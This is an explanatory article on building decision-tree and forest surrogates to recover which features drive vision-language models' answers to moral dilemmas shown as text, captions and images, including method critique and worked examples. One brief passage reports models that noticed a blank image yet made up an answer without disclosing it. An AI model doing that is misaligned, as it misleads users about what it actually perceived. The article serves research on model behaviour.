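# Surrogate models that recover the decision criteria of vision-language models

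## What is a surrogate of a vision-language model, and what is it meant to recover?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A surrogate is a second, much simpler model that learns to predict the VLM's answers. Researchers build surrogates because a VLM's answer does not show which features of the image or wording decided it, whereas a person can read a simple model, such as a decision tree, line by line. If the surrogate predicts the VLM's answers well, the features it uses are good candidates for the features those answers depend on.

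### Why the answers alone are not enough

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a VLM as a function that takes one visual and one textual input and usually outputs text. Most VLMs have three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers). A common design cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and produces one vector per patch. A language model generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. A fusion mechanism feeds the image's vectors into that calculation, so the next token depends on the image as well as the question.

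This process produces an answer but no record of what decided it. Suppose a VLM receives a drawing of a runaway trolley, with five people on one track and one on the other, and answers "yes" when asked whether to pull the lever. It may have done so because five people outnumber one, because the single person was old, because of a phrase in the question, or because it answers "yes" to nearly every question of this form. The answer alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

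It can even be hard to tell whether the picture mattered at all, because a model can score high on a visual test with or without using it. In *MMGist* (2026), models received only the text of questions from well-known visual tests and still got 66.7% right on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. But luck does not explain why Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a fixed-layout multiple-choice task about volume in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026). Other tasks in that study did require the picture, and removing it lowered accuracy by up to 60 percentage points.

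Removing part of a picture gives similar results. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) erased the object a question was about, and the models often still confidently affirmed that it was there, apparently inferring it from the surrounding scene. How often this happens varies a good deal between models. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) blanked the whole image for nine VLMs. The Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93–98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B answered in 72%. Hong and Quan also had people read responses in which a model had detected the blank image but made up an answer anyway. In 80% of these, nothing in the text revealed that the image was blank.

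*Mirage Probes* (2026) infers a model's reliance on the image by comparing its answers with and without the picture, because the output alone does not reveal it. A surrogate extends this comparison. The researcher changes many features of the input instead of one, collects thousands of answers, and estimates which features changed the answers and by how much.

### A model of the answers, right or wrong

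Write *h* for the model under study, *x* for an input and *h(x)* for the answer that *h* gives. A surrogate *g* learns from pairs (*x*, *h(x)*). An ordinary classifier learns from pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is the correct answer. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, who call *h* the "teacher", state the general task as choosing, from some family of readable models, the *g* that minimises

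L(*g*, *h*) + λR(*g*).

Here L measures how far *g* departs from the teacher, R measures how complicated *g* is, and λ sets how much closeness to the teacher to give up for a simpler *g*.

That formula does not include the correct answer. Suppose a VLM mistakes stop signs for speed limit signs whenever there is snow on them. A classifier trained on correct labels should learn to disregard the snow, whereas a surrogate should reproduce the VLM's mistake, so labeling the snowy signs correctly counts as an error. The difference is even clearer for moral dilemmas, because people do not agree on the correct labels and a surrogate does not need them.

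In practice, *g* and *h* seldom receive the same input, because a tree that branched on the brightness of single pixels would be no easier to understand than the VLM. Researchers therefore generate each test case from a configuration, a recorded list of variable values such as the number of people on each track and their ages and professions. The VLM gets the resulting picture or text, and the surrogate gets the list. This keeps the surrogate readable, but it can only identify features that the researchers included in the list.

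The idea predates VLMs by decades. Craven and Shavlik (1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained neural network and grows a decision tree from its outputs, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They already judged the tree by its fidelity, meaning how closely its predictions match the network's.

Some kinds of teacher can be copied exactly. Vidal and Ferry describe methods that compile a collection of decision trees into one tree with the same output for every possible input. Nobody can do this for a VLM, so its surrogate is always approximate, and the evidence that the two agree comes from a finite set of cases. Vidal and Ferry also cite a warning from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that an approximate surrogate adds another layer of opacity and possible error. Rudin advises using a model that is readable from the start wherever one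 works well enough. No such model can replace a VLM, so researchers have to measure how large the surrogate's error is.

### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree sorts cases by a sequence of tests and attaches a prediction to each end point, or leaf. Here is an invented one for the trolley example, predicting whether a VLM will say "yes" to pulling the lever:

- Does acting save more lives than it costs?
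  - No: predict "no".
  - Yes: is there a child among those who would die?
    - Yes: predict "no".
    - No: predict "yes".

Suppose the VLM has answered 800 such cases. In 400 of them, acting saves no more lives than it takes, and the VLM said "yes" to only 20. In another 100, acting saves more lives than it takes but kills a child, and the VLM said "yes" to 15. It said "yes" to 270 of the remaining 300. The tree agrees with the VLM on 380 + 85 + 270 = 735 of the 800 answers, or about 92%. The same counts give each leaf a probability of "yes" (5%, 15% and 90%) as well as a verdict.

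The usual training method, of which CART is the standard example, tries every available test at the top of the tree and keeps the one that leaves the answers on each side most uniform. It then repeats the search within each branch. The method is greedy, meaning that it never revises an earlier test in light of a later one. Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which searching over whole trees instead improved accuracy on new data by a few percentage points. A tree's readability depends mostly on its depth and number of leaves. The invented tree has two levels and three leaves, so it is about as easy to read as a tree can be.

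A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, often hundreds. Each tree trains on its own random resample of the data. With 800 cases, each resample is 800 draws with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and roughly a third do not appear at all. Most versions also restrict each test to a random subset of the features, which keeps the trees from being too similar. A single tree is unstable because a few changed cases can put a different feature at the top and so rearrange everything below it. Averaging many trees that vary in these ways reduces that instability.

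Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but trains them one after another, each correcting the errors left by those before it. In the 400 cases above where acting saves more lives, the VLM said "yes" to 285, so a first tree that tests only the number of lives would predict about 0.71 for all of them. That is too high for the cases with a child, where the true share of "yes" answers is 0.15, and too low for the rest, where it is 0.90. A second tree, trained on these errors, can lower the prediction for the cases with a child and raise it for the rest. Practical versions apply only a fraction of each tree's correction, which spreads the correction over many small trees. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used implementations.

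On complex tasks, a single tree rarely predicts as well as a forest or a boosted model, as Vidal and Ferry note. But both are harder to read, since nobody can take in five hundred trees by eye. Researchers who use either as a surrogate need a further calculation to work out how much each feature contributed.

### What counts as a decision criterion

A surrogate is meant to recover the VLM's decision criteria. A decision criterion is a feature of the input on which the model's answer systematically depends, together with the direction and size of that dependence. In the invented example, the presence of a child is one such feature. When acting saves more lives, a child among the victims lowers the share of "yes" answers from 90% to 15%. No single answer could show this, because the criterion is a pattern across many answers. Anyone who can query the model can look for that pattern without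 access to the model's internals.

A criterion in this sense is different from the mechanism inside the model. If a picture shows a child and also has the word "child" printed in it, a VLM might react to the figure, the word, or both. These are different computations, but a table that records only whether there was a child would show the same criterion each time. Similarly, a surrogate tree that predicts a VLM's answers well doesn't imply that the VLM contains anything like a tree. *Pando* (2026) trained language models to follow randomly drawn decision trees over ten named fields, such as a film's release year, with one to four of the fields deciding the answer. The paper did not claim that a tree was encoded even in these models. It used the trees to establish which features should decide each answer, so that other methods could be checked against them.

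A criterion also differs from the model's stated reason, which is the feature the model names as decisive when asked. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between two options described in text, for instance two drugs graded low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and name the attribute that mattered most. They also fitted a simple statistical model to the choices. It predicted about four in five choices on new problems, but the attribute it identified as the main driver matched the one the language model named in only about three in five cases. Freedman and Toni call their fitted model an "operational reconstruction" and not the ground truth, so a mismatch does not by itself prove the stated reason wrong, but it does mean that one cannot be used in place of the other.

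Asking models beforehand works no better. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict which sub-questions would decide a recommendation, then had them work through the same decision many times. The predictions had little relation to the sub-questions that mattered across those attempts.

Surrogates differ in how much of a model's behaviour they cover. A global surrogate, such as a TREPAN tree, imitates the model over the whole range of cases, while a local surrogate imitates it only near one case. The best-known local method, LIME, makes many small changes to a single input, records how the answer changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Global and local surrogates can give different accounts of the same VLM. Around a trolley case in which acting would kill far more people than it saves, the invented VLM answers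 "no" whether or not there is a child, so a local surrogate would give the child no weight. The global tree shows where the child does matter. Questions about a model's criteria in general, such as whether it weighs lives differently in pictures than in text, need a global surrogate.

### Other things that go by the name

Packt's *Global surrogates*, a textbook excerpt, points out that "surrogate" has more than one meaning. People also use the word for one opaque model that stands in for another, typically an open model that a researcher can inspect in place of a closed one. This can be a sensible way to run tests that the closed model's owner does not permit, but the stand-in is as hard to interpret as the original, so it does not reveal the decision criteria.

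In the social sciences, "surrogate" often means a language model that answers surveys in place of people. This reverses the roles, since the language model is now the imitator and human respondents are under study, though the term "fidelity" is still used. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested such surrogates on four public datasets. In all four, predicting the average human answer to each question came closer to individual people's answers than the language model did. This result has no bearing on whether a tree can imitate a model, because it measures only how well models imitate people.

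Readers are most likely to confuse a surrogate, which describes the answers a VLM already gives, with a decision tree that prescribes how the VLM should reach its answer. Some researchers give a VLM such a tree of questions and have it classify a picture by working down the branches. In the traffic-sign tree from *Decomposing Visual Classification* (Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues, 2025), the first question is about the sign's shape; if the VLM answers "triangle", the next is whether there is an exclamation mark inside. A language model wrote this tree and a person corrected it before the VLM had classified anything.

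Making a VLM follow a prescribed tree also changes its answers. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with asking for the category directly, using three VLMs and four sets of images. Accuracy was lower with the tree in all 12 pairings of VLM and image set. On handwritten digits, GPT-4o fell from 91.5% to 34.6%. A single wrong branch permanently rules out the correct category. Such a tree is therefore a poor guide to the criteria the VLM uses when it answers freely.

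Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave six VLMs moral dilemmas as text, as captions and as images, and asked for a yes or no each time. They then trained tree-based surrogates on the models' own answers to a set of trolley problems to estimate how much the number of lives, the characters' identities and a general tendency to act or refuse influenced the answers in each form.

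## How are the text, caption and image versions of a case made comparable?

Yang and colleagues asked Gemini whether to report a friend who had cheated on an exam. It answered "yes" when the scenario was described in text and "no" when it was shown in an image. They can attribute the change to the image only if they know that the two versions differ in nothing else. Interpreting surrogates also requires matched versions. If the image version of a trolley problem left out the victim's profession, trees trained on the image answers would give profession no weight. A reader might then conclude that profession stops affecting the VLM's answers when people are shown in an image, although the image didn't include anyone's profession.

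Yang and colleagues deal with this by generating every version of a case from one configuration, with a generator they named Moral Dilemma Simulation.

### From a configuration to an image

The generator builds a case in five steps:

1. It starts from a template for one of 23 dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, a sinking lifeboat or the cheating friend. Each dilemma sets two groups of people or two moral concerns against each other. The concerns come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.
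2. It sets the controlled variables. Three yes-or-no variables describe the act: whether the decision-maker uses direct physical force, whether the harm is a means to the goal or only a side effect, and whether the decision-maker gains from acting. Together they give eight versions of each dilemma. The other variables describe the characters: species, colour, gender, age, profession, wealth, fitness and education.
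3. It fills in the template, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, rewrites the result as one fluent paragraph that ends in a yes-or-no question.
4. It draws the scene. A constraint solver, which searches for arrangements that satisfy a set of rules, works out where everything can go. The generator then picks textures at random and renders a two-dimensional picture in the style of a sandbox video game, with the written paragraph included in the image.
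5. It saves the image together with a configuration file that records the true values of the controlled variables.

Because all three modes are based on the same paragraph, awkward wording from GPT-4.1-mini should affect them in much the same way. The paragraph and the drawn scene are not quite equivalent, though. Wealth, fitness and education have no visual form in the generator, so a VLM in image mode can learn them only by reading. There is also a small gap in the other direction, because the instructions to GPT-4.1-mini limit a list of characters to five entries, followed by an ellipsis. The paragraph can therefore omit some members of a group of ten people with many different jobs, while the configuration still counts all ten.

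### The three subsets

Yang and colleagues used the generator to make 84,240 cases in three subsets. The Quantity subset has 2,105 cases from nine dilemmas about sacrificing some lives to save others. Its characters are deliberately plain, and only the ratio of lives saved to lives lost matters. The Single Feature subset has 71,895 cases from all 23 dilemmas. It keeps the numbers on the two sides equal and changes one characteristic at a time, for instance by setting a human against a dog. The Interaction subset has 10,240 cases, all trolley problems, and varies several characteristics and the ratio of lives at the same time.

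The surrogates learn from the Interaction subset. Of the other two subsets, one holds the characters fixed and the other holds the numbers equal, so a tree trained on either could not show whether a VLM gives more weight to five lives or to a doctor's life.

Each character in the Interaction subset is black or white, male or female, and of high or low professional status, which makes eight possible profiles. The decision-maker and the group on each track each have a profile. With four ratios of lives (1:1, 1:2, 1:5 and 1:10), there are 8 × 8 × 8 × 4 = 2,048 configurations, which matches the published total. The generator produces five renderings of each configuration.

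The Interaction subset includes every combination equally often, so a character's gender gives no information about their status, and a surrogate can estimate the two effects separately. This is harder in ordinary data, where features tend to occur together. If most of the doctors in a set of photographs were men, for example, a tree might split on gender when the VLM was responding to the white coat, or the reverse.

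The subset is narrower than its size suggests, however. In the published examples with unequal numbers, the larger group is always on the trolley's current path, and the four ratios already account for all 2,048 configurations. So pressing the button never seems to take more lives than it saves. A surrogate can learn how much additional lives shift the VLM towards "yes", but not what the VLM does when acting would raise the death toll. The Quantity subset does cover such cases, with ratios from 1:10 to 10:1.

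The design also records profession only as high or low status, while the VLM reads about a particular job. Soldiers, doctors and artists count as high status, and chefs, blue-collar workers and unemployed people count as low. If a VLM treats doctors differently from soldiers, a surrogate that receives only the status will average over the difference.

### One trolley case in three modes

In one published example, the decision-maker is a white man with a white-collar job. A runaway trolley is heading for five white women. Three are unemployed, one is a chef and one is a blue-collar worker. Pressing a button would send the trolley onto another track, where it would kill one black woman, a soldier. The ratio is 1:5, the group on the current path has low status, and the soldier and the decision-maker have high status.

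In text mode, the VLM receives a paragraph that describes all this and ends with the question of whether the VLM will press the button, followed by the instruction "Answer the question with only yes or no."

Caption mode takes three requests. In the first, the VLM receives the image and writes a detailed description of it. In the second, it is told to copy out the text in the image, character for character. In the third, it receives its own description and transcript, without the image, and the same yes-or-no instruction.

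In image mode, the VLM receives the image and the yes-or-no instruction. The image contains the scene and the full paragraph, with small symbols in brackets that link people in the text to figures in the scene. The question about the button appears only inside the image.

Yang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 in every mode. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the VLM always picks the most probable one. This makes the answers nearly repeatable, so differences between modes are unlikely to be random variation between runs. It also hides how probable each answer was. A VLM that gives "yes" a probability of 51% produces the same answer as one that gives it 99%, and the surrogate is fitted only to that answer.

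The six VLMs were LLaVA-v1.6-34B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B, LLaMA-3.2-90B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash. They range from LLaVA, a research model with little safety training, to commercial systems with a good deal of it. Yang and colleagues ran LLaVA and the two Qwen models in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have changed some answers. They also switched off Gemini's adjustable safety filters to reduce refusals. Newer models have since replaced all six. For example, Google's *model versions* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, among its current stable models. The method carries over to newer VLMs, though their measurements may differ.

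### What each comparison is supposed to isolate

Caption mode adds a long description to the facts in text mode but still presents everything as text, so Yang and colleagues attribute any difference between a VLM's answers in these two modes to the added context. Caption and image mode are supposed to contain the same information in different forms, so the researchers attribute any difference between those answers to visual processing. Suppose a VLM answers "yes" in 80% of cases in text mode, 75% in caption mode and 50% in image mode. On this reasoning, the added context accounts for 5 percentage points of the 30-point fall and visual processing for 25.

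Earlier studies also compared pictures with descriptions of them. In the 2024 workshop paper *Is a Good Description Worth a Thousand Pictures?*, Memarian, Laleh and colleagues asked whether a language model could make moral judgments about images from descriptions alone. If so, developers could align a system that handles images by aligning its handling of text. They found virtually no loss in performance for GPT-4 and a relatively small one for LLaVA. By contrast, *Visual moral inference and communication* (2025) reported that text-only models missed fine-grained differences in how people judge images morally, and that models combining text with vision did better.

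Neither result shows whether caption and image mode are interchangeable for a surrogate. Two sets of yes-or-no answers can each be 80% correct and still disagree on up to 40% of cases, if their errors are on different cases. Memarian and colleagues were interested in how good the judgments were, whereas a surrogate has to reproduce the individual answers.

The subtraction works only if neighbouring modes differ in one respect, but the caption step introduces several differences. The caption prompt asks the VLM to describe "the moral dilemma", including the consequences and the moral conflict, as well as what is in the image. In caption mode, the VLM therefore answers with its own written moral analysis as part of the input, which it doesn't have in text or image mode.

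The analysis can be long compared with the original case. Gemini's captions for the Interaction subset average 180 words, while the paragraphs in the published examples are about 50 to 70 words long. A difference between text and caption mode could therefore come from the extra detail, the moral framing or having worked through the dilemma before answering. All three could loosely be called "context", but only the extra detail comes from the picture.

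The same problem affects the comparison between caption and image mode. If the number of lives has less effect on a VLM's answers in image mode, the reason may be that the input is a picture, or that the VLM wasn't asked to spell out the consequences first. A better-matched test would have the VLM write the same description in both modes and then answer, once with the image still available and once without it. A plainer caption request, asking only who and what is in the scene, would also help.

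### Reading the text and seeing the scene

In image mode, the VLM has to read a paragraph from pixels as well as look at the characters. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between caption and image mode to visual processing, which includes both tasks. But their explanation of the difference is mostly about the scene, particularly the influence of visible characteristics such as a person's gender or colour.

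A VLM's answers can change when it reads a question from an image, even if the image contains only text. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven VLMs the same questions as ordinary text and as images of that text. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the six VLMs in the moral study, solved 93.6% of a set of school maths problems as text and 30.7% as images. It solved 94.8% when it transcribed each image first and answered from the transcript, so it could evidently read the problems.

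Transcribing the text in an image before answering is close to caption mode without the description, so a large gap between caption and image mode can arise even when the image contains only words. But the figures for maths should not be applied to trolley problems. Sun and colleagues trace most of the drop from text to images to missing working. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters per answer for text and only 32 for images. In the moral study, every final answer is a single word, so there is no written working to lose at that stage. The drop also varies between sets of multiple-choice science questions. The same model's text and image scores were within a percentage point of each other on grade-school questions, but on graduate-level questions it scored 43.8% with text and 35.0% with images.

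Other work suggests that the effect is common but varies in size. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), showing knowledge questions as images instead of text lowered accuracy by an average of 15.2 percentage points across 18 models. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) gave models passages that contradicted what they had learned in training. LLaVA-v1.6-34B, another of the six VLMs, followed the passage 9 to 10 points less often when it came as an image. Poor reading probably doesn't explain this, since three smaller models in the same study, including a smaller LLaVA, transcribed such images almost perfectly but still used the text differently when it came as an image.

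Two more modes would help to separate the effect of reading the text from that of seeing the scene. One would show the VLM an image of the paragraph with no scene, and the other would give it the paragraph as text next to a blank image. *TokenSwap* (2026), which replaced words in questions with pictures, included both kinds of control and concluded that the factors they tested did not explain the drop in accuracy. This result gives some support to the idea that pictures have an effect of their own, but it comes from a different task, and Yang and colleagues ran neither control on their dilemmas.

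### How well the six models read the paragraph

Yang and colleagues did check whether the VLMs could read the text in their images. They compared each VLM's transcript with the true paragraph, using a measure of similarity between strings of characters, and state in the main text that all six scored above 95%. The scores in their appendix are less reassuring:

| Model | Quantity | Single Feature | Interaction |
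|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 95.05% | 97.25% | 94.28% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.92% | 99.62% | 99.60% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.71% | 99.34% | 99.67% |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B | 98.95% | 98.09% | 84.38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.12% | 95.06% | 67.27% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 99.33% | 97.72% | 98.38% |

GPT-4o-mini's score is below the claimed 95% even when averaged over all three subsets (91.78%). The lowest scores are on the Interaction subset, where they matter most because the surrogates learn from it.

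A low score may reflect refusals rather than misreadings, because the scores count a refusal to transcribe as a failure. GPT-4o-mini transcribed the Quantity paragraphs almost perfectly. If it was equally accurate on the Interaction paragraphs it did not refuse, and each refusal scored about zero, it must have refused roughly a third of them. The same calculation for LLaMA-3.2-90B gives about 15%. Yang and colleagues describe refusals to transcribe as rare and do not report how many there were, so some of the failures may be misreadings.

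Transcription failures weaken different comparisons depending on their cause. When a VLM refused to transcribe, Yang and colleagues used the true paragraph in caption mode. This keeps text and caption mode well matched but weakens the comparison between caption and image mode. The VLM had a perfect copy of the text in caption mode, but in image mode it had to rely on its own reading, which nobody had managed to check for those cases. If the failures were misreadings, the errors went into caption mode, so the difference between text and caption mode partly reflects bad transcription. Comparing text mode directly with image mode is risky whether the failures were refusals or misreadings.

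These doubts apply mainly to GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3.2-90B on the Interaction subset. They apply much less to Gemini and hardly at all to the Qwen models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, where the surrogates showed the most striking shift between caption and image mode. Refusals to answer the dilemma itself are a minor issue, at least for Gemini, the only VLM with published refusal rates. Of the 10,240 Interaction cases, it refused 0.55% in text mode, 0.91% in caption mode and 0.06% in image mode.

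A transcript can have a high similarity score and still contain an error that changes the case. The shortest of the published trolley paragraphs is about 300 characters long. Replacing "black" with "white" in a transcript of it would still leave a similarity of about 98%, but the surrogate would then use the wrong colour to explain the VLM's answer. A more direct check is to ask the VLM how many people are on each track and who they are, then compare its replies with the configuration file. Yang and colleagues asked Gemini factual questions of this kind about the Interaction cases, but they report only how often it refused to answer, not how often it was right.

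## How is a tree surrogate trained, and would a simpler model do?

After a VLM answers the 10,240 Interaction cases in one mode, the researchers have a table with a configuration and a "yes" or "no" in each row. Fitting trees to a table this size is quick and routine, but the decisions around the fitting need more care because several of them change which criteria the surrogate seems to reveal.

### From configurations to a surrogate

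The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Turn each configuration into columns of zeros and ones. In one-hot coding, every possible value gets its own column, which holds 1 if the case has that value and 0 if it doesn't. In the Interaction subset, the colour, gender and status of the decision-maker and of the two groups take up 18 columns, and the four ratios of lives take up another 4.
2. Take the VLM's answer as the target, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A refusal is neither, so the researcher either drops those cases or treats refusing as a third answer.
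3. Divide the cases into a training set, a validation set for comparing surrogates and a test set for the final check.
4. Fit a separate surrogate for each VLM and mode. Six VLMs and three modes make 18 surrogates. In a single pooled surrogate, the mode would be one more column, and a tree would have to test it on many branches to express that status matters in text but not in images.
5. Try several kinds of surrogate and keep the one that best predicts the VLM's answers on the validation set.

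Yang and colleagues trained four kinds of tree surrogate: XGBoost, CatBoost, LightGBM and a random forest. They write in the main text that they interpreted gradient boosting models, which describes only the first three, but in the appendix that they finally adopted the random forest for its "high fidelity and stability on test data". The appendix is more detailed, so the published results probably come from the forest. If they chose the forest using the same data as for the final check, its score on that data is too high, but the effect should be small because they compared only four models.

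### How a tree picks a split

To compare possible tests, CART measures how mixed each group of answers is by its Gini impurity. If a share *p* of the answers are "yes", the impurity is

G = 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)².

This is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the group differ (with the first put back before the second draw). It is 0 if all the answers agree and 0.50 if they are evenly divided.

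Take 100 invented answers, of which 50 are "yes", so the impurity is 0.50. One possible test is whether acting saves more lives than it costs. Suppose the VLM said "yes" in 40 of the 50 cases where it does and in 10 of the 50 where it doesn't. Each group then has an impurity of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. A test of profession might instead give 30 of 50 and 20 of 50, with an impurity of 0.48 in each group. The first test lowers the impurity by 0.18 and the second by only 0.02, so the tree starts with lives saved. (When the groups differ in size, CART averages their impurities in proportion to size.)

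One-hot coding can put an ordered variable at a disadvantage in a tree. Suppose the VLM says "yes" in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of cases at ratios of 1:1, 1:2, 1:5 and 1:10, with the same number of cases at each ratio. If the ratio is a single numerical column, one test can separate the two lower ratios from the two higher ones, which lowers the impurity by 0.08. If each ratio has its own column, a test can only separate one ratio from the other three, which lowers the impurity by at most 0.06. A characteristic that moves the share of "yes" from 32% to 68% lowers it by about 0.065, so it would come first in the tree under one-hot coding and second under numerical coding. Yang and colleagues used one-hot coding for the ratios. Later splits can pick up the rest of the ratio's effect, so the coding should matter less for a large forest than for one small tree.

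The greedy search can also miss a rule. For example, a VLM might answer "yes" exactly when the decision-maker and the person on the side track have the same colour. In a balanced design like the Interaction subset, half the answers are then "yes" for each colour of the decision-maker, and likewise for each colour of the other person, so splitting on either person's colour alone doesn't lower the impurity, although the two colours together determine every answer. A tree finds such a rule only if it splits on one of them by chance. Random forests have more chances to do so, because they choose each split from a random subset of the features.

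### Five renderings of one configuration

The five renderings of an Interaction configuration differ in details such as layout and textures, but their columns are identical. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of rows to training and 20% to testing, the chance that the training set includes at least one of a test row's other four renderings is about 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. A deep enough tree can therefore score well by repeating the answers it saw in training for the same configuration.

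In an extreme case, a VLM might give each configuration an arbitrary but stable answer. A surrogate tested on random rows would predict these answers almost perfectly, because the same configurations would also appear in its training data. A researcher might then read decision criteria from a tree that had only memorised the answers. On configurations absent from training, the same surrogate would be right about half the time.

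Splitting the data by configuration avoids this problem. For example, 1,638 of the 2,048 configurations, with all their renderings, could be used for training and the other 410 for testing. Using the same split for text, caption and image mode also means that the three surrogates are tested on the same cases. Yang and colleagues do not say how they split their data. If they split by row, their comparison of candidates would have favoured methods that memorise well, such as random forests with deep trees.

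Survey researchers face a similar problem when one person answers many questions. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) therefore treats respondents, rather than single answers, as the independent units. For a VLM, the independent unit is the configuration. If all five renderings of a configuration always got the same answer, 10,240 rows would contain no more information than 2,048. A standard error computed as if the rows were independent would then be too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

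### A model that nearly always says yes

In image mode, LLaVA-v1.6-34B chose to act in nearly all the Quantity cases, whatever the ratio of lives. Suppose a VLM answers "yes" to 98% of the Interaction cases, which leaves 205 "no" answers. A surrogate with no splits, which always predicts "yes", agrees with it 98% of the time. This describes the VLM accurately and is perhaps the most important thing to know about it, but the high fidelity doesn't mean that the surrogate captures any dependence on the input.

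A common response is to balance the data by weighting rare answers more heavily or discarding some common ones. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) did this when they trained a random forest to predict diabetes, which only 11.8% of the patients had. They then extracted a decision tree from the forest.

Balancing a surrogate's own training data can distort its results. In the example, each "no" would count as much as 49 "yes" answers, so the tree's branches would depend heavily on 205 "no" answers, possibly from as few as 41 configurations. The average predicted probability of "yes" would also fall from 98% to around 50%, hiding the general tendency to act, which Yang and colleagues wanted to measure. It is safer to train the main surrogate on the answers as they are and report the share of "yes" alongside it. A second, balanced surrogate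 can then show what the rare "no" answers have in common.

### True and perceived attributes

The configuration records what the generator put into a case, which may differ from what the VLM perceived. Suppose a VLM answers "yes" 90% of the time when it perceives at least five people to save, and 10% of the time otherwise. In text mode it always gets the number right, so the surrogate shows a gap of 80 percentage points. In image mode it misjudges whether there are at least five people in 40% of cases. The share of "yes" answers is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58% when there are five or more people and 42% when there are fewer, a gap of 16 points.

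The gap shrinks to 16 points, although the VLM applies the same rule in both modes. Miscounting therefore makes the VLM look insensitive to numbers. This could happen even with Yang and colleagues' images, which state the number in the paragraph, because a VLM can misread the text or rely on the drawn figures instead.

A researcher can tell the two explanations apart by training a second surrogate on the VLM's answers to separate factual questions about each case. If the number of lives matters much more in this surrogate than in the one trained on true attributes, the VLM is misperceiving the number. If it matters little in both, it is more likely that the number has little effect on the VLM's decisions even when perceived correctly.

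Perceived attributes have problems too. A VLM may count people more accurately when asked for the number directly than when it answers the dilemma. The perceived attributes are also no longer balanced. If a VLM often misclassifies female doctors as unemployed, gender and perceived status will be correlated, and the tree may attribute the effect of one to the other. Some questions require the true attributes, such as whether a VLM would treat black and white patients differently, whatever the reason.

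### Asking the model for more answers

Splits deep in a tree depend on little data. After eight tests that each halve the cases, 40 of the 10,240 rows remain, from just eight configurations, so chance can easily decide which test looks best. With a fixed set of answers, the only protection is to stop splitting early. But a VLM can answer more cases, which takes more requests.

Craven and Shavlik designed TREPAN around this possibility. Before it chooses a split, TREPAN collects all the tests on the path from the top of the tree to the current node. It generates random cases that satisfy them and has the neural network label these cases, until it has at least 1,000 to judge the split by. It also works first on the node with the highest value of

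reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the node. Suppose 30% of cases reach one node, where the tree agrees with the network 80% of the time. It scores 0.06 and comes before a node with a reach of 5% and a fidelity of 60%, which scores 0.02. On a task about recognising protein-coding DNA, the resulting trees averaged 10 internal nodes, compared with 155 for trees that a standard algorithm grew directly from the data, and they were slightly more accurate.

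Bastani and colleagues estimate the distribution of the inputs. To split a leaf, they draw new cases from the part of that distribution that reaches it. They prove that as the number of samples grows, the tree approaches the one that greedy splitting would produce from unlimited data. In a comparison on 12 benchmarks, their trees matched the original models more closely than CART's did on every benchmark, though often only by a little.

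They also extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model. On average, 52% of corresponding nodes were identical with 2,000 samples per split, and 67% with 20,000. Even with the larger sample, about a third of the nodes differed between trees, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on a single branch of a single tree.

Yang and colleagues worked with a fixed set of answers, but their generator would allow this kind of querying. The Interaction subset already includes every combination of its variables, so the extra cases would be new renderings of the same combinations. Going from 40 rows to 1,000 at the node described above would require 125 renderings of each of the eight configurations. The same requests may be more useful for testing new values of the variables, such as trolley cases in which acting raises the death toll.

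### Average effects instead of trees

A well-known line of research on the moral choices of language models uses no trees at all. It adapts the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. The main measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between profiles, such as two applicants for immigration, whose attributes the researchers draw at random. The AMCE of a value ℓ, compared with a baseline value ℓ₀ of the same attribute, is

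AMCE = E[Ȳ(ℓ, A) − Ȳ(ℓ₀, A)].

For a VLM, Ȳ(ℓ, A) is the share of "yes" answers when the attribute has the value ℓ and the other attributes have the values A. E is the average over all combinations A, weighted by how often each occurs in the experiment.

Here is an invented example for the status of the person whom acting would kill:

| Ratio of lives | Low status: "yes" | High status: "yes" | Difference |
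|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 10% | −40 points |
| 1:10 | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Average | 70% | 50% | −20 points |

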